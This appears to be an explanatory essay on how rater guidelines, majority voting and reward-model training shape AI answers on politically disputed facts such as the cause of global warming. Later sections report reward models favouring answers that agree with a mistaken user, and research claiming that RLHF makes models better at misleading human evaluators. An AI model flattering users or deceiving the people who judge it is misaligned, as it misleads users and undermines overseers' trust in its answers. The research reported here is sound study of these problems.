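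Suppose 30% of the public rejects a claim, and the evidence gives them a 1% chance of being right. Dividing a 300-word answer by public acceptance would give their view about 90 words, while dividing it by evidence would give it three. OpenAI did not specify how to combine acceptance and evidence, or whose acceptance counts. Its preference for views supported by reliable sources suggests that it did not mean a simple opinion poll, but its wording allows that reading.

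OpenAI's Model Spec treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda, on the grounds that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China censors discussion of them. Both refusing to answer and giving a pleasant account of the square's monuments that omits the killings violate the Spec.

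That answer could serve as a model for the warming question, since it states what happened and then reports separately that some people deny it and why. Its subject is easier, though, because the denial comes mainly from a foreign government, and few American raters are likely to take its side. OpenAI also says the model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user. A rater who doubts climate science may see a detailed account of the evidence as an attempt to persuade.

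OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", which is directly relevant to politically disputed facts. The newest version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganised the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

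Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that under the new Spec, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. When a user demanded that the model pick a side, the approved reply in the 2025 version was to flip an imaginary coin, so OpenAI seems to have relaxed its position on opinions. This change shouldn't affect settled facts. Naming the main cause of warming isn't taking a side the way endorsing a tax is, although a rater who considers the science open will think it is. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall, both philosophically and in practice.

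An AI grader also has to interpret vague rules. OpenAI has used a reasoning model to rank answers according to the Spec, and found that the rankings broadly matched the views of the people it consulted. But it called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warned that rankings would depend on which model interpreted it. The grader had been trained on data related to human preferences, and OpenAI thought this was likely to influence how it interpreted the rules. Where the wording is vague, a grader may therefore rely on patterns from earlier votes, including votes by raters who faced the same vague wording.

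### Two colliding rules at xAI

xAI warns against both false balance and one-sidedness in its training document for tutors. It tells them that Grok, its chatbot, should avoid stating that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". On its own, this rule favours the direct answer about warming, but one of the document's worked examples supports the opposite approach.

In that example, a user asks what the US government is doing about the "border crisis". Grok's answer lists more patrol agents, new surveillance technology, aid to Central America, work on the asylum backlog, deportations and changes to legal immigration. The document rates this answer "a violation of our principles". Its analysis faults the answer for implying that the government is doing enough, for leaving out the government's critics, and for not "giving different viewpoints equal value" to maintain neutrality.

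The two rules are compatible if tutors apply the warning about merit to facts and the demand for equal value to opinions. What the government has done is a matter of fact, while whether it has done enough is largely a matter of opinion. On this reading, the border answer failed because it implied a verdict on a question of opinion. Even then, "equal value" is a stronger demand than is needed to correct this example, since a sentence about what critics say would have fixed the omission.

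However, none of the passages that Business Insider published limits the rules in this way, and another example makes that reading less plausible. Asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok said yes, but added that racism is often systemic and affects marginalised groups differently. The document criticises Grok for asserting a subjective view without considering alternative perspectives. It also criticises the word "however", saying the answer should have remained "a hard yes". Tutors are thus expected to look for both more perspectives and fewer qualifications in the same answer. The disagreement is partly about whether "racism" means any racial prejudice or a system of unequal power, so it is not simply factual. By contrast, the document praises an answer that calls the "one-drop rule", an old American test of who counted as Black, antiquated and overly simplistic,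 although that is also a judgement and the answer offers no opposing view.

Two tutors comparing the direct and debated answers about warming could reach opposite decisions, and each could point to a rule in the document. A tutor who accepts the science could decide that the two sides do not have equal merit and reject the debated answer. A tutor who sincerely believes that the science is unresolved could reject the direct answer for failing to give different viewpoints equal value.

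xAI's other instructions don't settle the matter. Tutors should reward Grok for minimising equivocation, which favours the direct answer. They should also discourage it from following popular narratives uncritically and from unprompted "activism" on climate, which a sceptical tutor could hold against the direct answer. A separate project on "political neutrality" focused on teaching Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

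The rules would no longer contradict each other if tutors first judged whether both sides have merit and applied the equal-value rule only if they do. But the outcome would then depend on that first judgment, where the tutors disagree. If 60% of them believed the science was unresolved, 60% would still vote for the debated answer, as they might have done without guidelines. So the document would need to specify how to judge merit, for instance by the published positions of named scientific bodies.

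Who the tutors are therefore matters as much as it did for InstructGPT. Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training methods appeared to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs, and one thought the process was designed to filter out people with more left-leaning views. Another, who had worked in the industry before, thought the focus on political issues was fairly normal. These impressions from a few anonymous employees don't establish the political make-up of the workforce.

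### What remains secret

Current instructions to human raters are mostly confidential, and the documents that outsiders can read are old for the industry. InstructGPT's instructions and OpenAI's reviewer guidelines both date from 2022 or earlier. xAI's tutors were still using their document in early 2025, but it is not publicly known whether they still do. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Business Insider at the time that little was known about how companies such as OpenAI or Meta trained their chatbots on polarising issues.

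Public information about Google's and Meta's guidelines is more fragmentary. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating Gemini's answers could no longer skip prompts that required specialised knowledge. They were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the knowledge they lacked. The Swiss annotator's labels were least reliable on the positions that annotator knew least about, so these notes could be valuable, but only if Google gives such ratings less weight in training.

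Reuters reported in August 2025 on internal Meta standards that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors. The standards allowed a chatbot to produce false content if it stated explicitly that the content was untrue. This rule works only if someone first recognises that the claim is false. Neither report revealed how raters should treat a fact that one political side rejects.

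A leaked page may also misrepresent the full guidelines. Raters often receive clarifications after their first instructions. In 2023, OpenAI described weekly meetings with its reviewers, where a question about climate answers could have been resolved without any public record. Some companies also supply lists of approved websites, which raters could use to settle factual disputes that the written rules leave open.

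The public rulebooks are more up to date, but they describe how models are meant to behave. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system in May 2024, but still had considerable room for improvement. When it released the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models still did not fully reflect the rules. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that companies have little independent guidance for writing such documents, and offer their own.

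With a few sentences, a developer could make its rater guidelines much clearer about claims that are settled but politically disputed. It could name the body or type of evidence that decides whether a claim is settled, tell raters to follow it even when they disagree, and include examples unwelcome to each side. Some companies may already do this privately. Where they don't, raters fall back on their own beliefs, and the result depends on how the developer combines their ratings.

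## What a majority vote teaches a model about truth

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, developers usually train only on the majority's choice, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). This is a sensible way to filter out mistakes on most facts, for reasons the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. His reasoning also shows how the method can fail on the cause of global warming.

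### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of the vote. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the two premises of his theorem in modern terms. The competence premise is that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. The independence premise is that one voter's being right or wrong doesn't change the chance that another voter is right. If both premises hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

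If each rater independently has a 62% chance of choosing the accurate answer, the chance that a majority of five raters (at least three) choose it is 10(0.62)³(0.38)² + 5(0.62)⁴(0.38) + (0.62)⁵, or about 72%. With 101 raters, the chance that a majority choose it is about 99%.

Now suppose the pool contains two political groups. When raters compare the direct and debated answers about warming, members of group A prefer the direct, accurate one 90% of the time, and members of group B prefer it 20% of the time. If 60% of the pool belongs to group A, the accurate answer gets 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the votes. The table shows the results for three such pools when the developer draws raters at random.

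| Pool (A/B) | Votes for the accurate answer | Majority of 5 picks it | Majority of 101 picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 62% | 72% | 99% |
| 50/50 | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 30/70 | 41% | 33% | 3% |

None of these pools meets the competence premise, because members of group B are usually wrong. The majority vote in the first two pools still becomes more accurate as raters are added, since a randomly drawn rater is right more often than not. In the 30/70 pool, a randomly drawn rater is usually wrong, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

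Political disagreement also undermines independence. Raters who work alone can still make the same errors because, as *Jury Theorems* explains, shared evidence and ways of thinking are common causes of their votes. Raters who follow the same news outlet are an obvious case. Suppose a contractor staffs each five-person panel from a single town, so all five raters belong to the same group. If 60% of panels come from group A, the majority picks the accurate answer about 62% of the time, no more often than a single rater would. Enlarging the panels doesn't help, because nearly every group A panel will be right and nearly every group B panel will be wrong.

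Even if raters choose the accurate answer on the great majority of factual questions, that record is a poor reason to trust their majority on global warming. If their errors cluster on a few political subjects, one rater's error is a sign that others have erred too, so their votes are not independent across the whole set of questions. Looking only at the political questions can restore independence, but the raters may not be competent on those questions. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension between the premises of independence and competence, and *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (2012) argues that no interpretation of probability justifies both at once.

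### From a narrow vote to near certainty

A developer can also skip the majority label and train the reward model on every vote. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share p of raters who prefer the accurate answer equals σ(gap), where the gap is that answer's score minus the other's. Solving for the gap gives:

gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training recovers the vote shares exactly if some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest fit. With only two answers, some pair of scores always fits, so a 62% vote for one answer becomes a gap of 0.49 points between its score and the other's, a 55% vote becomes 0.20 points, and a 41% vote becomes −0.36 points.

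These gaps look modest, but the next step of training magnifies them. In the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues start from, tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The rescaling affects both answers equally, so it drops out of the odds between them:

tuned odds = starting odds × e^( gap / β ) = starting odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^( 1/β )

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before tuning, then after tuning on the 60/40 pool's ratings it favours the accurate answer by about 134 to 1. With the 50/50 pool it favours the accurate answer by about 7 to 1, and with the 30/70 pool it favours the other answer by about 38 to 1.

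The climate evidence, prompt, guidelines and training method are the same in all three cases. Changing only who is recruited to rate turns a model that almost always gives the accurate answer into one that almost never does. The rater mix has the largest effect when the vote is nearly even, which in this example happens when group A makes up about 43% of the pool. Raising group A's share from 38% to 48% increases the tuned model's rate of accurate answers from about 20% to about 80%.

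Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that even at 0.1, the mildest setting in that range, an 80/20 vote leads to a model that writes the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They consider this a defect on questions such as how best to reduce income inequality, where they want a model to reflect a range of views.

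Reproducing the raters' split would be no better on a settled claim. With β at 1 and equal starting odds, the model from the 60/40 pool would give the accurate answer 62% of the time and tell the other 38% of users that scientists are still debating. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a method for matching a model's answers to raters' preferences, but requires the match only for prompts that have no single correct answer. On warming, the model should be nearly certain, but the vote could make it nearly certain of the wrong answer.

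A model's starting odds can offset a bad vote. If the model favoured the accurate answer by 1,000 to 1 before tuning, the 30/70 pool would reduce that to about 26 to 1, and users would seldom see the debated answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that for a given reward, tuning hardly changes how often a model makes an error it was already almost certain to avoid. But this protection weakens quickly as β falls. With β at 0.01, the same 41% vote would outweigh starting odds of a trillion to one.

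These odds assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that tuning reaches its exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, and real reward models generalise across prompts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They had a reward model score several candidate answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates made errors more common where the reward model tended to favour agreeing with the user, and rarer where it favoured correcting the user.

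Experiments also show that the source of the preferences can change a model's politics. In *PoliTune* (2024), Llama3-8B moved right on a political questionnaire when trained on right-leaning preferences and left when trained on left-leaning ones. But the researchers chose those datasets to produce a political shift, and the questionnaire measures ideology rather than accuracy.

### Every vote or only the majority's

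Keeping only the majority's choice makes the training data more lopsided than the raters' votes. Suppose the developer collects many similar pairs of answers about warming and has five randomly drawn raters judge each pair. In the 60/40 pool, the accurate answer wins 62% of the votes but 72% of the majority labels. The reward model fits whichever percentage is in its training data.

| Pool (A/B) | Tuned odds from every vote | Tuned odds from majority labels |
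|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 134 to 1 for the accurate answer | about 10,600 to 1 for |
| 50/50 | 7 to 1 for | 43 to 1 for |
| 30/70 | 38 to 1 against | about 960 to 1 against |

When a pair of answers has only one label, the winner has won every recorded comparison, and no finite gap between the two answers' scores fits a 100% vote. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero at any finite β, the strength of the drift penalty. The penalty can slow the approach to that result but can't prevent it.

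Training on every vote should preserve the difference between a 62% vote and a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair of answers. They trained some reward models on all the votes and others on majority labels. On pairs from one dataset where nobody had rejected the majority's choice, the models trained on every vote gave that choice an average probability of 67%, against 79% for those trained on majority labels. Using every vote made the models more cautious, but both kinds still favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. When the researchers used the gap between the two answers' scores to pick out divided pairs, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5.

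Keeping every rater's vote may still help in other ways. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on all the ratings reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Using all the ratings also provided more training examples, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well. Toxicity is partly a matter of judgement, though, so a minority that finds an answer offensive gives the developer information about how the answer affects people, whereas a minority that rejects climate science gives information about its own beliefs but not about the climate.

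Whether a developer should amplify the majority depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues point out that amplification helps when disagreement is random error, because it removes noise much as a jury does. But a developer can't tell from a 62% vote alone whether each rater is right 62% of the time or the pool contains the two groups in the example.

Recording who cast each vote would reveal the two groups, but not which of them is right. *BA-DPO* (2026) presents a method for removing raters' biases from training, but acknowledges that votes also can't measure a bias that all raters share. They show only how raters' biases differ. Someone still has to decide which tendencies count as bias and which as quality.

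### How a compromise answer can win

So far each vote has been between two answers, but models write many answers to the same question, and with three or more the results can be stranger. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the reward model's input leaves out something that affects raters' choices, such as their politics. They call this hidden context, and they prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

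The 60/40 pool now also has a third answer, a "denial" that says flatly that humans aren't warming the planet. Group A prefers the direct answer to the denial 90% of the time and group B 20% of the time, as before. Both groups prefer the debated answer to the denial 90% of the time.

| Answer | Against direct | Against debated | Against denial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 62% | 62% | 62% |
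| Debated | 38% | – | 90% | 64% |
| Denial | 38% | 10% | – | 24% |

The direct answer beats each of the other two head to head, but the debated answer has the highest average vote share, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives it the highest reward, by about 0.06 points. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model prefers the debated answer to the direct one by about 1.8 to 1. Without the denial answer in the data, the same raters would have produced odds of 134 to 1 in favour of the direct answer. Training can therefore favour false balance as a compromise even when most raters prefer the truth.

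The outcome also depends on which answers the raters saw. If the model seldom writes flat denials, few comparisons will include one, and the direct answer will keep its lead. A developer who adds extreme answers to the training data for variety could unintentionally change the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose that members of group B actually prefer the direct answer to the denial 80% of the time. If they voted honestly, the direct answer's average would rise to 74% and it would win easily. If they instead voted for the denial over the direct answer 80% of the time, they would produce the result in the table, where the debated answer they like best comes first. Few raters are likely to know this, but votes cast against the direct answer out of party loyalty have the same effect.

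In the paper's example, an imaginary college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help those students. It wouldn't help with questions about global warming, because people who reject the science may feel as strongly as those who accept it.

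### Could a model learn accuracy elsewhere?

The arithmetic above covers only the warming question, but a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, most of them unrelated to politics. Raters who disagree about the climate mostly agree about chemistry, geography and recipes. If raters usually prefer accurate answers on those subjects, the reward model may learn to reward accuracy in general, including on warming, whatever the raters think about it.

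Zhang and colleagues' data support the premise that politics plays a small part in most disagreements between raters. In samples of response pairs that divided raters, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

Suppose that 2% of comparisons concern settled but politically contested claims and come from the 30/70 pool, so accurate answers win 41% of those votes. Suppose also that accurate answers win 80% of the votes on everything else, which brings their share of all votes to about 79%. A reward model that treated accuracy the same way on every subject would then score accurate answers about 1.34 points higher, including on global warming, and the tuned model would favour the accurate answer by more than 600,000 to 1.

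However, a reward model's score can depend on the subject of the prompt. The model could fit the votes better by rewarding accuracy in general but penalising it on climate questions, and training pushes it towards the better fit. The two accounts therefore differ on whether political comparisons are numerous and distinctive enough for the reward model to learn this exception.

Results from Ali and colleagues offer some support to each side. Models they trained only to be less toxic gained nearly as much emotional awareness as models trained for it, so a general sense of a good answer seems to have carried over. The effects of raters' politics were narrower. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 5 percentage points higher on it than models trained on conservatives' ratings, but the two didn't differ significantly in toxicity. By analogy, a model might carry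 a preference for accuracy from chemistry to climate science, yet still make an exception on a subject where raters' politics shaped its training. The analogy is loose because the experiment didn't test factual claims.

Shapira and colleagues give reason for caution about the optimistic account. They gave public reward models questions from general-knowledge tests along with a user's mistaken belief, and compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so other considerations often outweigh a general preference for accuracy even on trivia. The researchers suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, which would make the problem worse for questions about global warming. Still, corrections scored higher on most prompts, and a user who only asks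 what causes warming states no belief for the model to agree with.

Measuring the political lean of existing reward models can't by itself show whether votes caused it, because the lean may come from the text used to train a model before any votes were added. A controlled experiment could test this by training three versions of the same starting model on the same large set of non-political comparisons: one with no political comparisons added, one with political comparisons labelled by a 60/40 pool, and one with those same political comparisons labelled by a 30/70 pool. Each version would then answer neutral questions about settled claims, some disputed by the left and others by the right, including claims absent from the training data.

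If accuracy generalises, all three versions should answer correctly, and the make-up of the pool should hardly matter. If the model learns an exception from political votes, the version trained on the 30/70 pool should do worse on the claims its raters rejected, and the gap should widen as the share of political comparisons rises. Errors on claims absent from training would show that the exception had spread beyond the questions raters voted on.

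## What reward models and AI graders have been found to prefer

In the published experiment closest to this design, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models without using raters. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones on subjects with almost no political content. The researchers then used them to score political statements, and did the same with reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. Both kinds mostly gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

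### Scoring 13,855 pairs of political statements

The test set, TwinViews-13k, consists of 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements and was instructed to keep each pair similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

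The researchers first scored the pairs with three open reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was larger in the larger models. The models also differ in training data and method, so size may not explain the larger gap.

The team then trained its own reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It used four datasets of true and false statements. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw out false answers, FEVER covers facts about people, places and things from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. GPT-4 and Gemini generated the fourth, a set of obvious facts and falsehoods. An MIT News article about the work gives the location of the British Museum as an example of a true statement, and "The Danube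 River is the longest river in Africa" as a false one.

The team trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. Left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Regressions on the scores show how the lean varies by topic. For each topic, the table gives the predicted chance that a rater would choose the left-leaning statement, calculated by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the topic's coefficient combined with the baseline coefficient.

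| Topic | Reward models trained on preferences | Reward models trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 80% | 52% |
| Renewable energy | 70% | 53% |
| Labour unions | 66% | 56% |
| Death penalty | 62% | 46% |
| Taxation | 47% | 49% |

Fulay and colleagues report an especially strong left lean on climate, energy and labour unions, but climate stands out only in the models trained on preferences, and unions only in those trained on truth. Both groups of models lean slightly right on taxation. The figures for the preference-trained models are rough, because each topic's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

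The effect is small in the truth-trained models. Their baseline gap of 0.05 points corresponds to a 51% chance of choosing the left-leaning statement, compared with 63% for the preference-trained models. But tuning can magnify small gaps. With β at 0.1, the 0.23-point gap on labour unions would become odds of about 10 to 1.

### Checks for political content and wording

Political material in the truthfulness datasets could have caused the lean, so the researchers searched for it by keyword and read the matches. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. One SciQ question asked what is primarily to blame for recent global warming, with "human actions" as the correct answer. Before training the models in the table, the researchers removed the political examples they had found, so those models were taught little or nothing directly about the climate.

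Wording was another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model might penalise the word and appear to have a political lean. The team tested this with a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-generated facts, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

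### What the pairs measure

Most of the TwinViews pairs express stances, such as whether the law should require paid family leave, rather than checkable facts, so they can't be used to measure how a reward model's political lean affects its accuracy. A reward model that favours the left's position on a carbon tax may still score answers about the cause of warming correctly, and a left lean might even help it there. The same lean could make it less accurate on the fall in unemployment under President Reagan.

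The machine-written pairs are also uneven. One pairs a call for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with a statement that opposes same-sex marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". A reward model trained to avoid harmful answers might score the second statement lower for disparaging a group, regardless of what it had learned about conservatism. The right-leaning statements were also harder to recognise. A small language model used to check the pairs gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative.

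### Rival explanations for the lean

There appears to be no direct replication of the truth-training result so far, but later work bears on several possible explanations.

Reward models trained to favour true statements leaned furthest left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. They barely leaned left on climate, the clearest case of a settled fact that supports one side's policies. These results fit poorly with one explanation for the lean, which is that the facts favour the left's positions, so a model that learns to reward truth also rewards those positions.

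*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the goals of alignment training lean left. This might apply to reward models trained to prefer harmless answers, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a model trained only on text about rivers and museums.

The lean could also be a side effect of fine-tuning on any narrow dataset. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics, written from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning viewpoint. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same direction as the training data. Fifty workplace-advice answers about hiring and performance reviews moved the model left almost as far as the left-leaning economics set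 did. Even an economics set meant to be balanced moved it slightly right. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning shifted models' scores on a political questionnaire regardless of what the training data contained.

These experiments used language models that write answers, not reward models that score them. Still, they make it much less reassuring that a dataset contains no political content. A model may associate the tone and choice of subjects in a dataset of encyclopedia facts with one political side. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in Fulay and colleagues' work, told MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out biases that nobody intended.

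Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training the same reward models with the labels reversed, so that the false statement in each pair is marked as the better one. If rewarding true statements causes the left lean, the reversed models should lean right. If they also lean left, the cause is probably the fine-tuning or the language model that the reward model started from.

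### Values inherited from pre-training

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the starting model is one cause of a reward model's preferences. The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then compared the rankings of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while models built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

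The ten models had different training histories, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. In a separate series with more data, the Llama and Gemma models became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

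Fulay and colleagues left open where the bias in reward models comes from, and Christian and colleagues attribute it to pre-training. Their experiments make this plausible, but the experiments measured preferences for single words, not political statements or facts. If political associations are as durable as those word preferences, raters' votes may matter less than a calculation based only on how the votes divide would suggest. If 2% of the comparisons in a dataset of 77,000 concerned settled but politically disputed claims, the dataset would contain only about 1,500 votes on them, which may be too few to override what the model learned in pre-training.

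Pre-training text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning material. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify large samples of documents by political leaning. In the Pile, the collection used to pre-train Pythia, they found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In a set of preference data for OLMo 3, a newer open model, the ratio was 4.46 to one. The great majority of documents in both had no political leaning.

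Across several models, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the stances the models expressed. The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for Pythia, the model family the truth-trained reward models were built on, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. The pre-training explanation therefore has the least support for the truth-trained reward models, whose lean most needs explaining. These correlations also don't establish that changing the data would change a model's stances.

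### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a more mixed pattern than a simple left lean in how reward models score answers to survey questions. The study used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which asked for opinions and had no correct answers. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

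The models most closely matched Americans from the South and people with less formal education, and were a poor match for people with more extreme political views. The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

This seems to conflict with Fulay and colleagues' result, especially since two of the seven models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's, had leaned left on TwinViews. But TwinViews shows only which side of a pair scores higher, while Elle's measure also depends on how evenly a model spreads its scores over the possible answers. A reward model that scores every answer almost equally would resemble a group whose members disagree, and would poorly match a group with strong, uniform views. This could explain the poor match with the political extremes, though Elle did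 not test it.

The disagreement gives developers a reason not to call a reward model "left-leaning" based on one test. Neither study shows how the models would score the direct answer about warming or the one that presents it as debated.

### Agreement with the user and a confident tone

Two other tendencies affect accuracy more directly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. That year, Hosking and colleagues also found that an assertive tone affected how many factual errors raters noticed. Both studies used models that are now old, and developers have since tried to correct these biases.

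The biases persist in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five such models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They kept only the questions on which, when the user expressed no view, a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user and measured how often the model favoured the user's answer.

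| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63% | 60% |

The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each reward model had already shown that it could identify the right answer. A user who asks why scientists can't agree on the cause of global warming is also suggesting a wrong answer. A reward model with this tendency could favour an answer that treats the cause as disputed, even if every rater accepted the science.

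The same tendency appears in chatbots' political answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but shifted right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican.

Fein and colleagues also added hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge. This bias would favor a direct, correct answer about warming, but it would also favor a flat denial. On an open question such as the origin of COVID-19, it works against the best answer, which admits uncertainty. Training can also push the other way when raters are told to reward humility, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows.

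The researchers found a simple way to reduce the confidence bias. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging without lowering average accuracy on a standard benchmark. The same technique failed for sycophancy, because weakening agreement with mistaken users also weakened agreement with users who were right or caused other problems. Developers can also overcorrect. Several of the newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the old preference for long answers, penalised correct answers for being long.

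### Whether training teaches models to mislead raters

In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues made the stronger claim that training on human approval makes models better at deceiving the people who judge them. In one experiment, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. RLHF made the model more convincing to human evaluators but did not make its answers correct more often.

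A 2026 reanalysis of this experiment's code found that the training program had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. The model could do little but guess and invent support for its guess. When the second team gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with reward.

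The reanalysis covered only one setting and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Cutting the stories again in the new setup lowered accuracy but did not reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The second team still accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have no time to read long sources.

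The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces deception. However, the reply applies to many raters of political facts, who have time to judge how convincing an answer sounds but not to check whether it is true.

### AI graders on political material

Replacing human raters with AI graders may only change the source of the bias. An AI grader has no party membership and can apply the same instructions thousands of times, but it starts as a language model with the inherited associations described above.

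AI graders can rate partisanship much as people do. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' ratings of 250 news segments with human ratings. The models' ratings accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in the human ones. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini did about equally well, although earlier research had reported different political leanings for them. This is encouraging for measuring slant, but a segment's slant doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

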